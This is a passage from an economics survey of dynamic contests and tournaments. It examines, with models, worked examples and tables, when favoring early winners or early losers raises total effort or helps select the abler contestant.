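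Each fight favors the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent needs one win to keep its position and the challenger needs two to take it, as at 1–0 in a best-of-three. If the contest consisted of one such fight, the firms would spend 31% of the prize, compared with 50% in a single even battle. But if the market shifts every round, they spend 80% of the prize over five rounds and 90% over ten, and the total approaches 91% as the number of rounds grows. If shifts are less frequent, spending approaches the same limit more slowly.

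A stronger bias raises the limit on total effort further, to 99.8% of the prize if the challenger must win three battles. A bias toward the current winner reduces effort in each fight, but it makes incumbency more valuable, and every new shift gives the incumbent another position to defend. The result depends on the incumbent being able to lose its whole advantage at once. If each win added to the incumbent's head start, the challenger would eventually give up, as in an ordinary tug-of-war.

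Rent dissipation can be nearly full even when the two firms are unevenly matched and the lead rarely changes hands. In the version where the challenger needs three wins, it spends one twenty-first as much as the incumbent in the first battle of each fight, and it takes over in one fight out of 176. The firms need about 80 rounds to spend 90% of the prize, even if the market shifts every time. The model has no discounting, so a firm values a prize at the end of those 80 rounds as much as one today.

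Deng and colleagues give Nokia, Kodak and Blockbuster as examples of firms that lost their dominance when smartphones, digital cameras and fast internet connections changed their markets. These cases show that such a shift can wipe out a lead, but because the incumbent fell in all of them, they do not show how often incumbents survive. They also do not show whether the chance of a shift made either side invest more beforehand.

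## When does helping the early winner raise effort?

Both contests in Meyer's model always take place, whereas an early win can shorten a best-of-three. The firm cannot see how hard its two employees work, but it can give the winner of the first contest a fixed advantage in the second. The employees are identical, so luck alone decides the first contest. Meyer found that the firm should still give the winner this advantage, even though the employees dislike risk.

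### Why a small bias costs so little

Extra effort helps a contestant only when it turns a narrow defeat into a win, so rivals work hardest when a round is likely to be close. A close finish is most likely when two equal rivals compete without bias. Slightly favoring one of them barely lowers that likelihood, because the curve relating it to bias is flat at its peak. The resulting loss of effort is second-order, which means that halving the bias cuts the loss to about a quarter.

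The benefit arises in the first round, where the rivals now also compete for the bias. The value of a small bias is roughly proportional to its size, so halving the bias only halves the benefit. The benefit is therefore first-order and exceeds the loss if the bias is small enough. Barbieri and Serena explain Meyer's result this way.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose performance is effort plus luck, and an effort of e costs e²/2. The only prize is worth 1 and goes to the winner of round two. In each round, the difference between the two rivals' luck is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. The density g(x) measures how likely the difference is to be near x, and G(x) is the chance that it is below x. The winner of round one gets a head start of b in round two.

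If both rivals exert the same effort in round two, the winner of round one wins again with probability G(b). One more unit of effort by either rival shifts the gap between them by the same amount, so it raises that rival's chance of winning by g(b). Both therefore exert an effort of g(b), including the one who starts behind. In *Selecting the Best when Selection is Hard*, Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2022) study how a firm can pick the abler employee. They prove that rivals exert equal effort in each round of a similar contest.

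In round one, winning raises a rival's chance of getting the prize from 1 − G(b) to G(b), a gain of 2G(b) − 1. The cost of effort in round two is the same either way and cancels out. One more unit of effort raises the chance of winning round one by g(0), so each rival exerts an effort of g(0)(2G(b) − 1). Over both rounds, this gives:

effort per rival = g(b) + g(0)(2G(b) − 1)

The table sets effort in the unbiased contest at 100.

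| Head start for the first winner | Effort in round one | Effort in round two | Total | First winner's chance in round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1s | 8 | 99.5 | 107.5 | 54% |
| 0.2s | 16 | 98 | 114 | 58% |
| 0.5s | 38 | 88 | 127 | 69% |
| 0.8s | 58 | 73 | 130 | 79% |
| 1.5s | 87 | 32 | 119 | 93% |
| 3s | 100 | 1 | 101 | 99.9% |

Doubling the head start from 0.1s to 0.2s doubles the effort gained in round one from 8 to 16 but quadruples the effort lost in round two from 0.5 to 2. Because the loss grows faster than the gain, total effort peaks at a head start of about 0.80s, where it is 30% higher than without a bias. With a head start of 3s, the first round practically decides the contest, and total effort falls almost back to its level without a bias.

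Without a bias, nobody works in round one because there is nothing to win. Splitting the prize equally between two unbiased rounds would not raise total effort. Effort in this example is proportional to the prize, so each round would produce 50. With the bias, a single prize motivates work in both rounds.

These formulas describe an equilibrium only if luck matters enough or the cost of effort rises fast enough. The rivals must also be about equally able. If one is much stronger, that rival will usually win the first round, and the bias will widen an existing gap, so the loss of effort will no longer be second-order.

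### How much should the first round count?

A fixed head start does not depend on how decisively the first winner won. Klein and Schmutzler (2015), in *Optimal Effort Incentives in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied a firm that can take this margin into account. The firm can split a fixed budget between a first-round prize and a second-round prize, and it awards the second-round prize to the employee with the higher weighted sum of both performances. If both rounds have equal weight, an employee who won the first by ten points starts the second ten points ahead.

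With normally distributed luck and the cost of effort used above, Klein and Schmutzler found that the firm should save the whole budget for the second prize. The best weight on first-round performance, relative to second-round performance, is the variance of luck in the second round divided by its variance in the first. If luck varies equally in both rounds, the firm should add the two performances. If the standard deviation of luck is twice as high in the first round as in the second, first-round performance should count a quarter as much as second-round performance.

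When the rounds are equally noisy, this design raises total effort by 41%, compared with 30% for the best fixed head start. On the scale of the table, each rival exerts 71 in each round. Effort in round two is almost the same as with the fixed head start, and most of the improvement comes from round one, where effort rises from 58 to 71. Because every extra point carries over when margins count, even an employee who is sure to win or lose the first round has a reason to do better in it, which a fixed head start does not provide.

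Klein and Schmutzler say that their design raises total effort by at least 41% over two separate contests that each carry half the budget, and by more if one round is noisier than the other. But a firm that cares only about total effort could instead put the whole budget into the round it measures more accurately. Their formulas imply that the gain over this alternative is at most 41%, and that it shrinks as the difference in noise grows. If the standard deviation of luck is twice as large in one round as in the other, the gain is 49% over two separate contests but only 12% over putting the whole budget into the more accurate round.

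Some firms need steady work and cannot make up for a neglected first round with a great second one. Klein and Schmutzler model this by having the firm maximize the product of effort in the two rounds. The best weight on the first round is then the ratio of the standard deviations instead of the variances. If the first round's standard deviation is twice the second's, this change raises the first round's weight from a quarter to a half, because the firm puts more value on getting some effort in that round.

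The exact weights depend on the assumptions about luck and cost, but Klein and Schmutzler prove that some positive weight on the first round raises total effort under many such assumptions, as long as there is a second-round prize. A small weight raises first-round effort to first order and has no first-order effect on second-round effort. This is true even if the first round already has a large prize of its own.

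This also holds whether or not the employees learn the first-round result before the second round. Employees who know the result work hard after a close first round and ease off after a lopsided one, while the others choose a single level of effort in between. Average effort is the same in both cases, given the cost of effort used here.

### When early effort already counts

*Tournaments with Midterm Reviews* (Gershkov and Perry, 2008) tests the argument in a setting where early effort has a lasting effect of its own. Students take a final exam and perhaps a midterm. Studying early in the term can also help in the final, so the final alone gives students some reason to start early. An exam can rank one student first or end in a tie.

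A midterm that counts toward the overall ranking tends to raise effort before it and lower effort after it. Gershkov and Perry found that, compared with having no midterm, giving both exams equal weight can reduce total effort, but using the midterm only to break a tie in the final always increases it. A tie is most likely when both students work equally hard, so a little more effort before the final does not change the chance of a tie. The tie-breaking rule therefore gives students a reason to work in the first half of the term without reducing their effort in the second.

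The midterm should count for more than a tie-breaker but less than the final. The more early studying helps in the final, the less the midterm should count.

Gershkov and Perry also let the organizer vary the prizes, as a firm can with raises. The organizer should then make doing well in the final review worth more to the midterm winner than to the midterm loser. This lowers effort in the second half but raises it by more in the first. Total prize money should be highest when the same person wins both reviews and lowest when both end in a tie.

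### Where the gain disappears

The argument for a small bias depends on luck, because luck makes the resulting loss of effort in round two second-order. Without luck, as in the earlier pair of all-pay auctions, a head start for the first winner reduces effort in round two by as much as it raises effort in round one.

The kind of bias also affects how much effort rises. Suppose the rivals play two Tullock rounds in which every unit of effort costs the same, and the only prize, worth 1, goes to the winner of round two. Without a bias, they exert 0.5 in total. If the first winner's effort counts three times as much in round two, effort there falls to 0.375. But the first winner now expects 0.5 more from round two than the first loser does, so the rivals together exert 0.25 in round one, and the total rises to 0.625. This multiplier raises effort by 25%, slightly less than the 30% gain from the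 best fixed head start in the earlier illustration.

A head start of 0.1 in the same two rounds lowers total effort instead. The first winner works 0.1 less in round two, and each rival still wins half the time. This saving makes winning round one worth 0.1, and the rivals exert only 0.05 to win it. Total effort falls from 0.5 to 0.45. In this contest, a unit of head start replaces a unit of the leader's effort, which did not happen when the cost of effort was rising and luck was added to performance.

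Sometimes the organizer controls the prizes but not the bias. *Incentives versus competitive balance* (Möller, 2012) studies how best to spread prizes across Tullock contests when good performers in the first round have an advantage in the second. The organizer must weigh the incentive to win early against the damage an early win does to later competition.

In the example with the multiplier of three, a prize of 1 produces a total effort of 0.625 if it goes to the winner of round two and 0.5 if it goes to the winner of round one. The organizer should award the whole prize in round two, even though that round is lopsided. The same is true for any multiplier above 1, although the benefit shrinks toward zero as the multiplier grows. A prize in round two makes the advantage from winning round one worth competing for, so round one needs no prize of its own.

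### A head start for no reason

Every bias described so far in this section depends on past results. Meyer's bias has a fixed size, while Klein and Schmutzler's grows with the margin of the first win. In Möller's contest, the advantage also comes from doing well in the first round, but the organizer does not choose it.

Even a head start that nobody has earned can help an organizer who cares about the highest effort by any single contestant. Denter and Sisak (2016), in *Head starts in dynamic tournaments?*, found that giving a small head start to one of two identical contestants raises the highest individual effort without lowering total effort, provided that the contestants interact over more than one period.

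A motive that Klein and Schmutzler describe may explain this. A contestant who knows they are ahead has an extra reason to work early, because a larger lead will discourage the opponent later. One who is behind has a reason to hold back, because closing the gap would make the leader work harder. When neither starts ahead, these motives cancel out on average. A head start determines in advance who is likely to lead, so one contestant works harder and the other eases off. In a single round there is no later effort to influence, and when performance is effort plus luck, as in the illustration above, a head start would only lower both contestants' effort.

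### Can the designer keep the promise?

A bias toward the early winner raises effort only if the contestants believe the designer will apply it. Once the first round is over, the designer already has the extra effort from that round and has an incentive to drop the bias. In the illustration with the best fixed head start, dropping it would raise second-round effort from 73 to 100.

Contestants who foresee this will not work for an advantage they do not expect to receive. First-round effort then falls from 58 to zero, and total effort from 130 back to 100. Economists call this a commitment problem, because the designer would be better off if they could not change the rules later. Most of the models above avoid it by assuming that the designer sets the rules in advance and cannot change them.

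A designer who also judges performance can still misreport the results after publishing the rules. Klein and Schmutzler point out that a firm would want to report a tie after every first round, since employees work hardest when they believe they are level. Klein and Schmutzler suggest leaving the reports to people with no stake in the outcome, inside or outside the firm.

Another way to keep the promise is to give the winner help that is hard to take back. Drugov and colleagues give the example of consulting and law firms that assign their best mentors to the juniors who perform best. By the time the firm chooses its next partner, those juniors have already learned from their mentors. The firm can't cancel that advantage, but it could still offset it by judging them more strictly.

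A first-round prize requires less trust because the designer pays it right away. In the illustration, however, splitting the money between two unbiased rounds gives a total of only 100. The split would still suit a firm that needs some work in both rounds, but it gives up the whole 30% gain from the bias.

The larger the lead, the more tempted the designer is to level the contest, because a rival far behind may give up. In *Optimal Dynamic Contests*, Smith and Moscarini (2007) give this as the reason for their conjecture about penalizing the leader, even though contestants who expect the penalty have less incentive to take the lead.

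## When does helping the early loser raise effort?

A catch-up rule lowers effort in the first round, so it raises total effort only if effort in later rounds rises by more than it fell in the first. This can happen in a best-of-three contest, but not in Meyer's two contests between identical employees.

### Leveling the second round

Barbieri and Serena studied a best-of-three Tullock contest between equally able rivals, in which a designer announces a separate effort multiplier for every score in advance to maximize total effort. They proved that exactly one set of multipliers is best. Under that set, both rivals' efforts count equally at 0–0 and 1–1, but at 1–0 each unit of the trailing rival's effort counts three times as much as the leader's.

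The figure of three comes from the prize spreads. At 1–0 the leader has 3V/4 at stake and the laggard V/4, so the leader exerts three times as much effort. Tripling the weight of the laggard's effort exactly offsets this, so each rival wins the round half the time.

The leader then exerts effort of 12V/64 in the second round and the laggard 4V/64. After subtracting that effort, the leader's position at 1–0 is worth 28V/64 and the laggard's is worth 4V/64. Winning the first round is therefore worth 24V/64 more than losing it, and each rival exerts effort equal to a quarter of that difference. Expected combined effort is 12V/64 in round one and 16V/64 in each of the next two rounds. The total is 44V/64, about 7% more than the 41V/64 without a bias.

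The catch-up rule lowers expected effort by 9V/64 in the first round, but raises it by 4V/64 in the second and 8V/64 in the third. The third-round increase arises because rivals reach that round half the time instead of a quarter of the time, though they fight no harder once there. The winner of the first round now wins the contest 75% of the time, the same as if every round were a coin toss, so strategic momentum has disappeared.

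### How much help is too much?

Let p be the leader's chance of winning the second round, which the designer can set anywhere between 0 and 1 by choosing the multiplier. If the prize is worth 1 and the designer adds no bias at level scores, Barbieri and Serena's equations reduce to:

effort in round one = p(1 + p) / 4

effort in round two = p(1 − p)

expected effort in round three = (1 − p) / 2

total effort = 1/2 + (3/4) · p(1 − p)

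The table gives effort as a percentage of the prize.

| Weight of the laggard's effort at 1–0 | Leader's chance in round two | Round one | Round two | Round three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 90% | 42.8 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 56.8 |
| 1 (no bias) | 75% | 32.8 | 18.8 | 12.5 | 64.1 |
| 3 | 50% | 18.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 68.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 7.8 | 18.8 | 37.5 | 64.1 |

Meyer's reasoning about small biases still holds for the first two rounds. Raising the leader's chance from 50% to 51% adds about half a percent of the prize to effort in round one and barely reduces effort in round two. But it also makes a third round less likely, which lowers expected effort in that round by half a percent of the prize. The gain in round one and the loss in round three cancel, so the small loss in round two means that favoring the leader slightly reduces total effort.

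Too much help cancels the gain in effort. If the laggard's effort counts nine times as much in the second round, the laggard wins that round 75% of the time, so a third round is usually needed. But neither contestant then has much reason to work hard in the first round, and total effort falls back to 41/64 of the prize, the same as with no help.

A designer who could revise the rules after the first round would choose this ninefold weight. First-round effort can no longer change by then, and raising the weight from three to nine increases the remaining effort from 32/64 to 36/64 of the prize. But rivals who foresee the change exert only 5/64 in the first round, which eliminates the whole gain from the catch-up rule. Catch-up rules therefore have a commitment problem too, but here the designer is tempted to give the loser more help than promised.

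The best weight also depends on whose effort the designer values. In Barbieri and Serena's simulations, the best weight is about 2.4 if only the eventual winner's effort matters, as it might to an organizer hoping for a world record. At that weight, the leader wins the second round 56% of the time. The organizer prefers to keep the odds slightly in the leader's favor because the leader exerts about three times as much effort as the laggard in that round.

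### The role of luck

These results assume that a rival's chance of winning a round equals their weighted share of effort. Barbieri and Serena also raised effort to a power r before computing shares, so luck matters more when r is lower. For any r below 1, the designer should still level the second round, using a weight of ((2 + r)/(2 − r)) to the power r. If r is 1/2, this weight is only 1.29 and total effort rises by 0.5%. A catch-up rule adds little in such a noisy contest because an early win creates little momentum.

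Catch-up rules also stop helping when effort is very decisive. If r is above 2, the loser of the first round gives up, as in the all-pay best-of-three, so multiplying the loser's effort has no effect. The designer loses nothing, because the rivals already exert effort worth the whole prize in the first round.

Between these extremes, leveling every round remains best when r is slightly above 1, but Barbieri and Serena proved that it stops being best once r passes about 1.46. They did not find the best rule for every value in this range because the many possible combinations of strategies make the problem hard to solve.

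### Longer series and unequal rivals

In a best-of-five, the designer chooses a multiplier for each of nine scores. Barbieri and Serena solved this case numerically and found the same pattern. The laggard's effort should count three times as much when the laggard is one win behind and nine times as much when two behind. With these multipliers, their equations give total effort of about 79% of the prize, compared with 64% without a bias.

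The advantage of helping the laggard grows with the length of the series. Tripling the laggard's weight for each win they are behind makes every round of a best-of-n contest even. Total effort is then about 86% of the prize in a best-of-seven and 98% in a best-of-19, while without a bias it stays near 63% in long series. Deng and colleagues proved their limit for best-of-n contests whose rounds treat both rivals alike, and a strong enough catch-up rule removes it.

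However, the weights soon become impractically large for a sports league. A laggard who is 3–0 down in a best-of-seven needs a weight of 27, and one who is 9–0 down in a best-of-19 needs almost 20,000. Barbieri and Serena suggest that leagues can adjust home advantage, for example by reserving more seats for visiting fans or using video replays to limit the referee's discretion, but these measures could never make effort count thousands of times more.

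When the rivals differ in ability, the best rule depends on how they differ. Suppose one rival's effort is twice as effective as the other's. The designer can cancel this advantage by counting the abler rival's effort half as much when scores are level, and then apply the same catch-up rule as before. The abler rival's effort then counts a sixth as much as the other's when the abler rival is ahead, and one and a half times as much when the abler rival is behind. Each rival again has an even chance of winning each round.

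If the contestants differ in how much they value the prize or in their cost of effort, leveling every round no longer maximizes effort. In Barbieri and Serena's numerical examples, the effort-maximizing rule brings the overall odds closer to even than an unbiased contest would. In a single Tullock round, by contrast, a designer who can choose any multiplier maximizes effort by making such rivals equally likely to win.

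### When the bias cannot depend on who won

Some organizers have to fix the schedule before play begins. For example, a league may decide that one team plays at home first and the other second, regardless of who wins the first match. Barbieri and Serena found that such an organizer should not treat two equally able rivals, A and B, the same in every round.

Suppose A's effort counts double in the first round, B's counts double in the second, and neither has an advantage in the third. A usually wins the first round, so the second-round bias usually helps the laggard, and the fixed schedule has much of the same effect as a catch-up rule. By Barbieri and Serena's equations, effort in round one is 31.2% of the prize, down from 32.8% without bias, but it rises from 18.8% to 19.0% in round two and from 12.5% to 14.5% in round three.

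The best alternating multiplier is between 4.2 and 4.3. At that level, the rivals reach the third round 41% of the time, up from 25% without a bias. A wins the first round about two-thirds of the time but wins only 48% of the contests, because B's later advantage is worth slightly more than A's early one. If B wins the first round, B is ahead and also favored in the second, so A has only a 7% chance of tying the contest.

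An organizer free to set each round's multiplier separately can do a little better. In the best schedule that Barbieri and Serena found, A's effort counts 5.2 times as much as B's in round one, while B's counts three times as much as A's in round two and a third more in round three. A then wins the contest just under 49% of the time. All these schedules raise less effort than a rule that responds to results:

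| Rule in a best-of-three | Total effort, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|
| Equal weights in every round | 64.1% |
| Best alternating multiplier | 65.5% |
| Best schedule fixed in advance | 65.8% |
| Best catch-up rule | 68.8% |

A coin toss to decide who plays the part of A can make the unequal odds fair beforehand. It gives both rivals the same chance of winning without changing their effort. This solution fails when one rival is more effective than the other. If the difference is small, the organizer should give the abler rival the advantage in the first round and the weaker one the advantage in the second, so leaving the order to chance lowers expected effort. The best alternating schedule overcorrects for the difference and makes the weaker rival more likely to win.

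The gain from alternating is small and disappears in noisy contests. If r is below about 0.8, equal treatment is the best schedule an organizer can fix in advance. But in a best-of-five with r equal to 1, the best alternating multiplier rises to about 9.2.

### When the manager does not know who is abler

Helping the loser can also raise effort when the number of rounds is fixed, provided that the rivals differ enough in ability. In *Favoring the Winner or Loser in Repeated Contests* (Ridlon and Shin, 2013), a manager runs two Tullock contests between the same two employees, with a separate prize for each contest. The manager can learn who is abler only from the result of the first contest. Before that contest begins, the manager commits to a multiplier that will favor either its winner or its loser in the second.

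Ridlon and Shin found that favoring the loser raises total effort when the employees' abilities differ enough, but that favoring the winner raises it most when their abilities are similar enough.

An example shows how large the gap in ability has to be before helping the early loser raises effort. Suppose each prize is worth 1 and the employees know who is abler, but the manager knows only the size of the gap. The table gives total effort over both contests when the manager doubles the weight of one employee's effort in the second contest.

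| Effectiveness of the abler employee's effort, relative to the other's | Loser's effort counts double | No bias | Winner's effort counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 2 times | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 4 times | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 8 times | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The best policy switches from helping the winner to helping the loser when the abler employee is about 2.8 times as effective.

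If the employees are equally able, Meyer's argument applies and the manager should help the winner.

If one employee is four times as effective as the other, that employee wins the first contest 80% of the time without a bias. The loser is therefore probably the weaker employee, and helping the loser probably makes the second contest more even. If the weaker employee has lost, doubling the loser's weight raises effort in the second contest from 0.32 to 0.44. If the stronger employee has lost, it makes the contest less even, and effort drops to 0.20.

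The abler employee also has a reason to hold back in the first contest, because losing it brings double weight in the second. With a fourfold gap, this reduces the abler employee's prize spread from 1 to 0.65 and effort from 0.16 to 0.12. The weaker employee works slightly harder, because the first contest is now closer. Their combined effort falls from 0.32 to 0.30 in the first contest and rises from 0.32 to 0.38 on average in the second.

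This kind of holding back is what economists call the ratchet effect. The term usually describes workers who limit their output because good results would lead the boss to raise their targets. In the example, holding back also makes the first result less informative, since the abler employee now wins only 74% of the time.

The temptation grows with the amount of help. A weight of four would make the second contest even after a win by the abler employee, but it would cut that employee's first-round spread to 0.36. Total effort would fall to 0.62, less than with no bias. The best weight is about two, so the manager should correct only part of the difference.

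As in the best-of-three, a manager who waits for the first result before choosing the weight will help the loser too much. In the example, the manager would choose a weight of about 3.2. Employees who expect this hold back more in the first contest, so total effort falls from 0.68 to 0.65 and little of the gain remains.

Able contestants may hide their strength even when no rule penalizes winners. *Two-Stage Contests with Private Information* examines all-pay contests in which each contestant knows only their own ability. Able contestants prefer to appear weak before the second stage, while less able ones prefer to appear strong, so some contestants of different ability produce the same output in the first stage. A manager who relied on that output to decide whom to help could not tell these contestants apart.

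### Penalizing the leader when the contest has no fixed end

The designer has more to gain from helping the laggard in a tug-of-war, because the contest continues each time the laggard draws level. Smith and Moscarini studied a version in which two players exert effort continuously and the first to lead by a set margin wins. Luck also moves the score, and each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last. The designer chooses the prize and a scoring rule that can boost or penalize the leader at every point in the contest.

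They found that the leader always works harder than the follower, as Harris and Vickers had found in their research race. They also found that a larger prize can reduce expected total output, even if it costs the designer nothing. If the prize is too large, the players compete intensely at the start, and once one of them has more than a very small lead, both ease off for the rest of the contest.

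A designer who cannot fix this problem with more money might change the scoring instead. Smith and Moscarini conjecture that the best rule penalizes the leader. According to Karagözoğlu and colleagues, the support for this is numerical, so it remains unproven for Smith and Moscarini's model.

In a simple tug-of-war, a short calculation confirms it. Suppose two equal rivals play Tullock rounds in which every unit of effort costs the same, and a lead of two wins the prize. The designer can add weight to the laggard's effort whenever one rival leads by one. If p is the leader's chance of winning such a round, total effort as a share of the prize is:

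total effort = (3 − 2p) / (3 − p)

This share rises as p falls, so every increase in the penalty on the leader raises total effort.

| Weight of the laggard's effort | Leader's chance of winning the next round | Expected number of rounds | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 81% | 2.5 | 62.8% |
| 9 | 50% | 4 | 80.0% |
| 63 | 25% | 8 | 90.9% |

In the best-of-three, the designer should help the early loser only until the odds are even, because extra help can at most guarantee one more round. Here, by contrast, a heavier penalty on the leader can add rounds indefinitely, and total effort approaches the full value of the prize. The calculation assumes that delay has no downside and that the designer can make the laggard's effort count dozens of times more than the leader's. The designer would gain less from prolonging the contest if there were a deadline or an impatient audience.

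A deadline also changes which leads discourage effort. *To Fight or to Give Up?* studies rivals who watch each other's progress until a fixed date, when whoever is ahead wins. Effort is high while they are level and collapses soon after one takes the lead. Here too, a bigger prize or greater ability does not always raise total effort. The proposed remedy is to split the contest into parts, which an organizer could do without openly penalizing the leader.

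### Conditions that favor each policy

The table assumes that the designer wants to maximize total effort and that luck plays some part in each round.

| Condition | Help the early winner | Help the early loser |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the contest | Every round takes place whatever the earlier results | Helping the laggard makes further rounds more likely |
| Ability gap, in a contest with two fixed rounds | The rivals are about equally able | One rival is much abler, and the first result is a good guide to who it is |
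| Commitment | The designer can promise not to cancel the winner's advantage later | The designer can promise not to increase the loser's help later |

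## Does favoring early winners help pick the better contestant?

A firm choosing its next partner may care more about picking the abler candidate than about how hard the candidates compete. Its aim is then selective efficiency, which fell when the designer leveled the odds in the single Tullock contest described earlier. With more than one round, the firm can also use early results to adjust later ones, and it should usually favor the early winner.

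Meyer (1991), in *Learning from Coarse Information*, studied a firm that promotes one of two workers after a series of contests. The firm sees who won each contest but not by how much, and it can bias each contest based on the earlier results. Meyer found that the last contest should favor whoever is ahead, because this makes its result more informative. Effort plays no part in this argument, unlike in Meyer's 1992 paper on motivating employees.

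### A two-round example

Suppose one of two employees is better by 5 points, but the firm doesn't know which. In each round, luck changes the gap between their scores by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The better employee wins an unbiased round 69% of the time.

A second unbiased round does not improve the firm's choice. If the same employee wins again, the firm picks the person it would have picked anyway. If the other employee wins, the two results cancel out and the firm can do no better than choosing at random. It still picks the abler employee 69% of the time. Drugov and colleagues note that a second round brings no improvement whenever the two rounds are equally informative.

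Now suppose the winner of round one starts round two with 8 extra points, and the firm picks the winner of round two.

| Round-two scores, before the head start | How often | Choice without the head start | Choice with the head start | Chance that the choice with the head start is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First winner ahead | 57% | First winner | First winner | 83% |
| First winner behind by less than 8 points | 24% | Coin toss | First winner | 61% |
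| First winner behind by more than 8 points | 18% | Coin toss | First loser | 64% |

Without the head start, the firm cannot tell a narrow defeat from a heavy one. With it, the first winner loses the job only after a heavy defeat, which is better evidence than a narrow one that the other employee is abler. The head start raises selective efficiency from 69% to 74%. A firm that could see the exact scores and add them up would reach 76%, so the head start recovers most of what the firm loses by seeing only the rankings.

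If a catch-up rule gives the 8 points to the first loser instead, a first winner who loses round two is still the abler employee 61% of the time. The firm would pick the first winner whatever happened, so round two would not help it choose. In this example, the same is true of any head start for the first loser, however small.

A head start for the first winner can also be too large. If it is so large that the first loser can never overcome it, round two again tells the firm nothing. Let h be the ability gap and b the head start, and let G and g describe the difference in luck, as in the earlier illustration. Drugov and colleagues write selective efficiency as

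S = G(h) · G(h + b) + (1 − G(h)) · G(h − b)

The first term covers the cases in which the abler employee wins both rounds, and the second those in which the abler employee loses round one but overcomes the head start. S is highest when

G(h) / (1 − G(h)) = g(h − b) / g(h + b)

The left side is the odds that the first winner is abler, which are 2.24 to 1 in the example. The right side measures how strongly a tie in round two, after adding the head start, suggests that the first loser is abler. At the best head start, about 8.1 points, the two sides are equal, so a firm that saw such a tie would have no reason to prefer either employee.

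### Exceptions before the last round

Meyer's result for the last round extends to earlier rounds if well-chosen biases make the rankings as informative as the exact margins. The firm should then favor the leader in every round. Otherwise, Meyer found, the firm may gain by favoring the early loser in an early round, or by favoring one worker even when it rates both equally. A bias can lower the favored worker's chance of promotion, because the firm gives less credit for a win with help and counts a loss despite help more heavily.

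Favoring one of two equally rated rivals can also help by changing their effort. Kawamura and Moreno de Barreda (2014) showed in *Biasing selection contests with ex-ante identical agents* that a designer who wants an able winner should give one of two seemingly identical contestants a head start.

For example, suppose two rivals compete in an all-pay auction for a prize of 1, and each unit of effort costs the weaker rival 2.5 times as much as the abler one. The rivals know who is abler, but the designer does not. Without a bias, the abler rival wins 80% of the time. Now suppose the designer gives a head start of 0.4 to a rival chosen at random. When the abler rival gets it, the weaker one gives up, so the abler one always wins. When the weaker rival gets it, the abler one finds it worthwhile to make up the difference and still wins 80% of the time. On average, the abler rival now wins 90%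 of the time.

Drugov and Ryvkin (2016) found in *Biased Contests for Symmetric Players* that favoring one of two equal rivals can improve selection under other contest rules too, including ones in which luck matters. Whether it does depends on the form of the bias and on how the cost of effort rises.

### When luck swamps ability

*Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) examines whether there is any point in rewarding the first-round winner when ability barely affects the first result. Its model adds effort to Meyer's problem. In each of two rounds, an employee's performance is the sum of fixed ability, privately chosen effort and luck. The employees may have some idea which of them is abler, but the firm can't tell them apart. It sees who won round one, chooses a head start for round two, and then promotes the winner of that round.

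They proved that the best head start remains well above zero even as the ability gap shrinks toward zero. The example shows the pattern for employees who know no more about their abilities than the firm does. These employees exert equal effort in each round, so effort does not affect who wins.

| Ability gap, in points | Abler employee promoted, no head start | Best head start, in points | Abler employee promoted, best head start | First winner promoted, best head start |
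|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.1% | 8.3 | 90.3% | 88% |
| 5 | 69.1% | 8.1 | 74.2% | 82% |
| 1 | 54.0% | 8.0 | 55.2% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 50.4% | 8.0 | 50.5% | 79% |

As the gap shrinks, the first result and a narrow defeat in round two become weaker evidence of ability at the same rate. The head start depends on how strong these two pieces of evidence are relative to each other.

A firm that knew the margin in round one would want to promote the employee with the higher total, so it would carry that margin over in full. A firm that sees only the ranking has to use something like the average margin instead. Luck alone produces an average margin of 8 points here, so the head start does not vanish when the employees are almost equally able.

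The best head start therefore hardly depends on the ability gap, which helps because the firm rarely knows the gap. In their 2022 paper, Drugov and colleagues suggest always using the head start that is best as the ability gap approaches zero, which is 8 points in the example. They found that this rule achieves most of the possible gain for many distributions of luck. It does less well when luck is close to uniformly distributed and round two reveals more about ability than round one.

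### Early luck and late luck

In the last row of the table, results depend almost entirely on luck, but the round-one winner gets the promotion 79% of the time. Drugov and colleagues call this the persistence of early luck.

They also compared being lucky early with being lucky late. Suppose the employees are almost equally able and each outperforms the other once, not counting the head start. With normally distributed luck, the employee who was lucky first gets the promotion about 58% of the time. If the firm could add up exact scores, each would get it half the time.

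Early luck matters more than late luck whenever luck is normally distributed or produces fewer extreme results than a normal distribution, and also for some distributions that produce slightly more. If extreme results are common enough, late luck matters more, because the early loser is more likely to get lucky enough to overcome the head start.

### How effort strengthens the effect

The employees' effort starts to matter when they know more than the firm about which of them is abler. Drugov and colleagues found that the weaker employee then works less hard than the abler one in round one, rather than working harder to make up for lower ability, because the employees also consider how much effort round two will take.

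Suppose both employees know who is abler, the ability gap is 5 points, and the winner of round one gets an 8-point head start in round two. If the abler employee wins round one, they have a 13-point edge and round two is lopsided. If they lose, they have a 3-point deficit and round two is close, so both employees work 2.2 times as hard as they would in the lopsided round. The abler employee can avoid this extra work by winning round one, whereas a win by the weaker employee leads to it. The abler employee therefore works harder than the weaker one in round one, while in round two they always work equally hard.

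This makes the first result a better guide to ability, so the firm gives the winner a larger head start. In Ridlon and Shin's contests, where the loser of the first contest got the help, the more able employee instead held back, which made the first result less informative.

The effect can be small. One example has a prize of 1, an effort cost of e²/2 in each round and luck with a standard deviation of 1. If the employees know for certain who is abler, the best head start for an ability gap close to zero rises from 0.80 to 0.88, and the first winner's chance of promotion rises from 79% to 81%.

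Drugov and colleagues predict that early luck should matter most in jobs where teamwork lets people learn each other's abilities and where firms can rank performance but not measure it, as in management. Stronger competition for promotion should also make the effects of early luck last longer if employees have some idea who is more able. Testing these predictions would require data on the same workers' performance at several stages of their careers.

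### Advantages that come with identity

Social background or gender may give an employee a systematic advantage in the first round that doesn't reflect greater ability. Drugov and colleagues model this advantage as a known number of points added to one employee's first-round score. They compare a firm that must give any first-round winner the same head start with one that can vary the head start depending on who won.

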